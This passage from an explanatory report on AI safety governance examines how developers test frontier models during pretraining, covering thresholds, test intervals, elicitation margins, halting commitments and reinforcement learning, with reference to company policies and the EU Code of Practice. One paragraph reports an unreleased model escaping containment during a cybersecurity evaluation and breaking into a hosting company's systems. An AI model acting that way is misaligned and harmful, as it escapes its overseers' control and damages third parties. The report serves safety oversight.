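A developer can check whether a branch's score is below a threshold only if the threshold is a number. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, because most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was more specific about AI that speeds up its own development. One of its thresholds was a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But this threshold concerns the pace of a company's research, which a developer can't measure from a branch's test answers.

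Developers can set a limit on a test score and explain why a model scoring below it would be unable to cause the harm in question. They should set the limit before they see the results, since a company with a costly run under way will be tempted to move a limit that the run has just crossed. The argument still depends on the explanation being right. A low score on a test about software flaws doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous skills in biology, so a developer needs a separate analysis for each hazard.

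Testing a branch can also be dangerous. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a model OpenAI did not plan to release got past its containment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A branch that developers have cooled down and fine-tuned to bring out its hacking skills may be more dangerous than the main run. Because developers don't know the branch's score before they test it, they have to base its containment on how high it could score.

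### What rules and companies require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life. Signatories choose the trigger points for these tests, using measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. The Code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, though it refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes as possible standards.

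Company policies vary widely in how often they call for tests. In their December 2025 review, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% for test frequency because it was the only company that set intervals in both time and compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, or after six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The review scored written commitments, and companies may test more often than they promise.

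Even the best-rated interval, a fourfold increase, would have been too long for the invented run. It would have taken the run from 8 trillion tokens to 32 trillion, far past the limit of 22.6 trillion. The six-month interval would also have been too long, because the run would have reached about 26 trillion tokens by then.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced it with a substantially different version in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is organised around a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. The February version introduced reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, but a developer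 would still need a separate schedule for testing checkpoints. The August report covers some unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment.

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets EU and Californian rules, covers models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, but a pretraining checkpoint is not normally deployed in either way.

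OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model enters each next stage, and OpenAI may stop training if the evidence is insufficient. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. The news report mentions no fixed interval for capability tests during that stage.

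OpenAI's September guidelines address more directly whether a run may continue, though only for reinforcement learning. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a procedure in which someone from another team writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the argument, a prepared plan pauses all affected runs. A pretraining argument based on branches would benefit from the same procedure. In the invented example, the writer of the dissent report should ask where the 20-point elicitation margin came from.

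Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to the margin calculation. It calls for early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that may reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of tests.

None of these rules or policies appears to specify whether developers should cool down a checkpoint before testing it. The review by Stelling and colleagues doesn't score this either. Its results on capability testing cover elicitation, frequency, post-training improvements and third-party involvement. A company could therefore follow its schedule exactly and test only raw checkpoints. If the raw checkpoint in the example scored 14% instead of the branch's 22%, the same allowances would seem to leave 20 points for growth. The developer might then conclude that the run could safely continue to 45 trillion tokens, twice the limit based on the branch.

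A test also has little effect unless the company has decided what to do about a bad result. No company scored above 50% for a clear commitment to halt development when its safeguards are insufficient, and eight scored 25% or less. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of these policies, but if a condition leaves the decision to the company's discretion, no one can tell from it in advance which branch score would stop a run.

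### When the skill comes from reinforcement learning

Much of a modern model's agentic skill comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which happens after the stage tested with cooldown branches. A pretraining run could pass every test and still produce a base model that becomes dangerous within weeks of further training. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models "sometimes without major new training runs", which is one reason it wants tests it can run more often.

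Given this objection, a low branch score can't show that the later RL run is safe. The score can still support continuing pretraining to the next branch, because the main run does no RL before then. The developer needs a new argument before starting RL, and then a separate series of tests on checkpoints from the RL run.

A high branch score is still useful because it arrives early. If the invented run is due to end at 25 trillion tokens, a branch at 8 trillion leaves about 170 days before pretraining finishes, or 142 after four weeks of testing. Putting safeguards in place can take much of that time. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026, that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and eleven days later a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the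 workloads it covered. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work before the final training run to reduce the burden.

Developers can also make the early reading more relevant by running a small amount of RL on a branch. OpenAI did something similar at a later stage, when it held back its largest planned RL run and used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study model behaviour and check its safeguards. A small run can show that a little RL is enough to produce a dangerous skill. If it doesn't, the full run may still produce one, so the developer should keep the stronger safeguards ready until it has tested checkpoints from that run.
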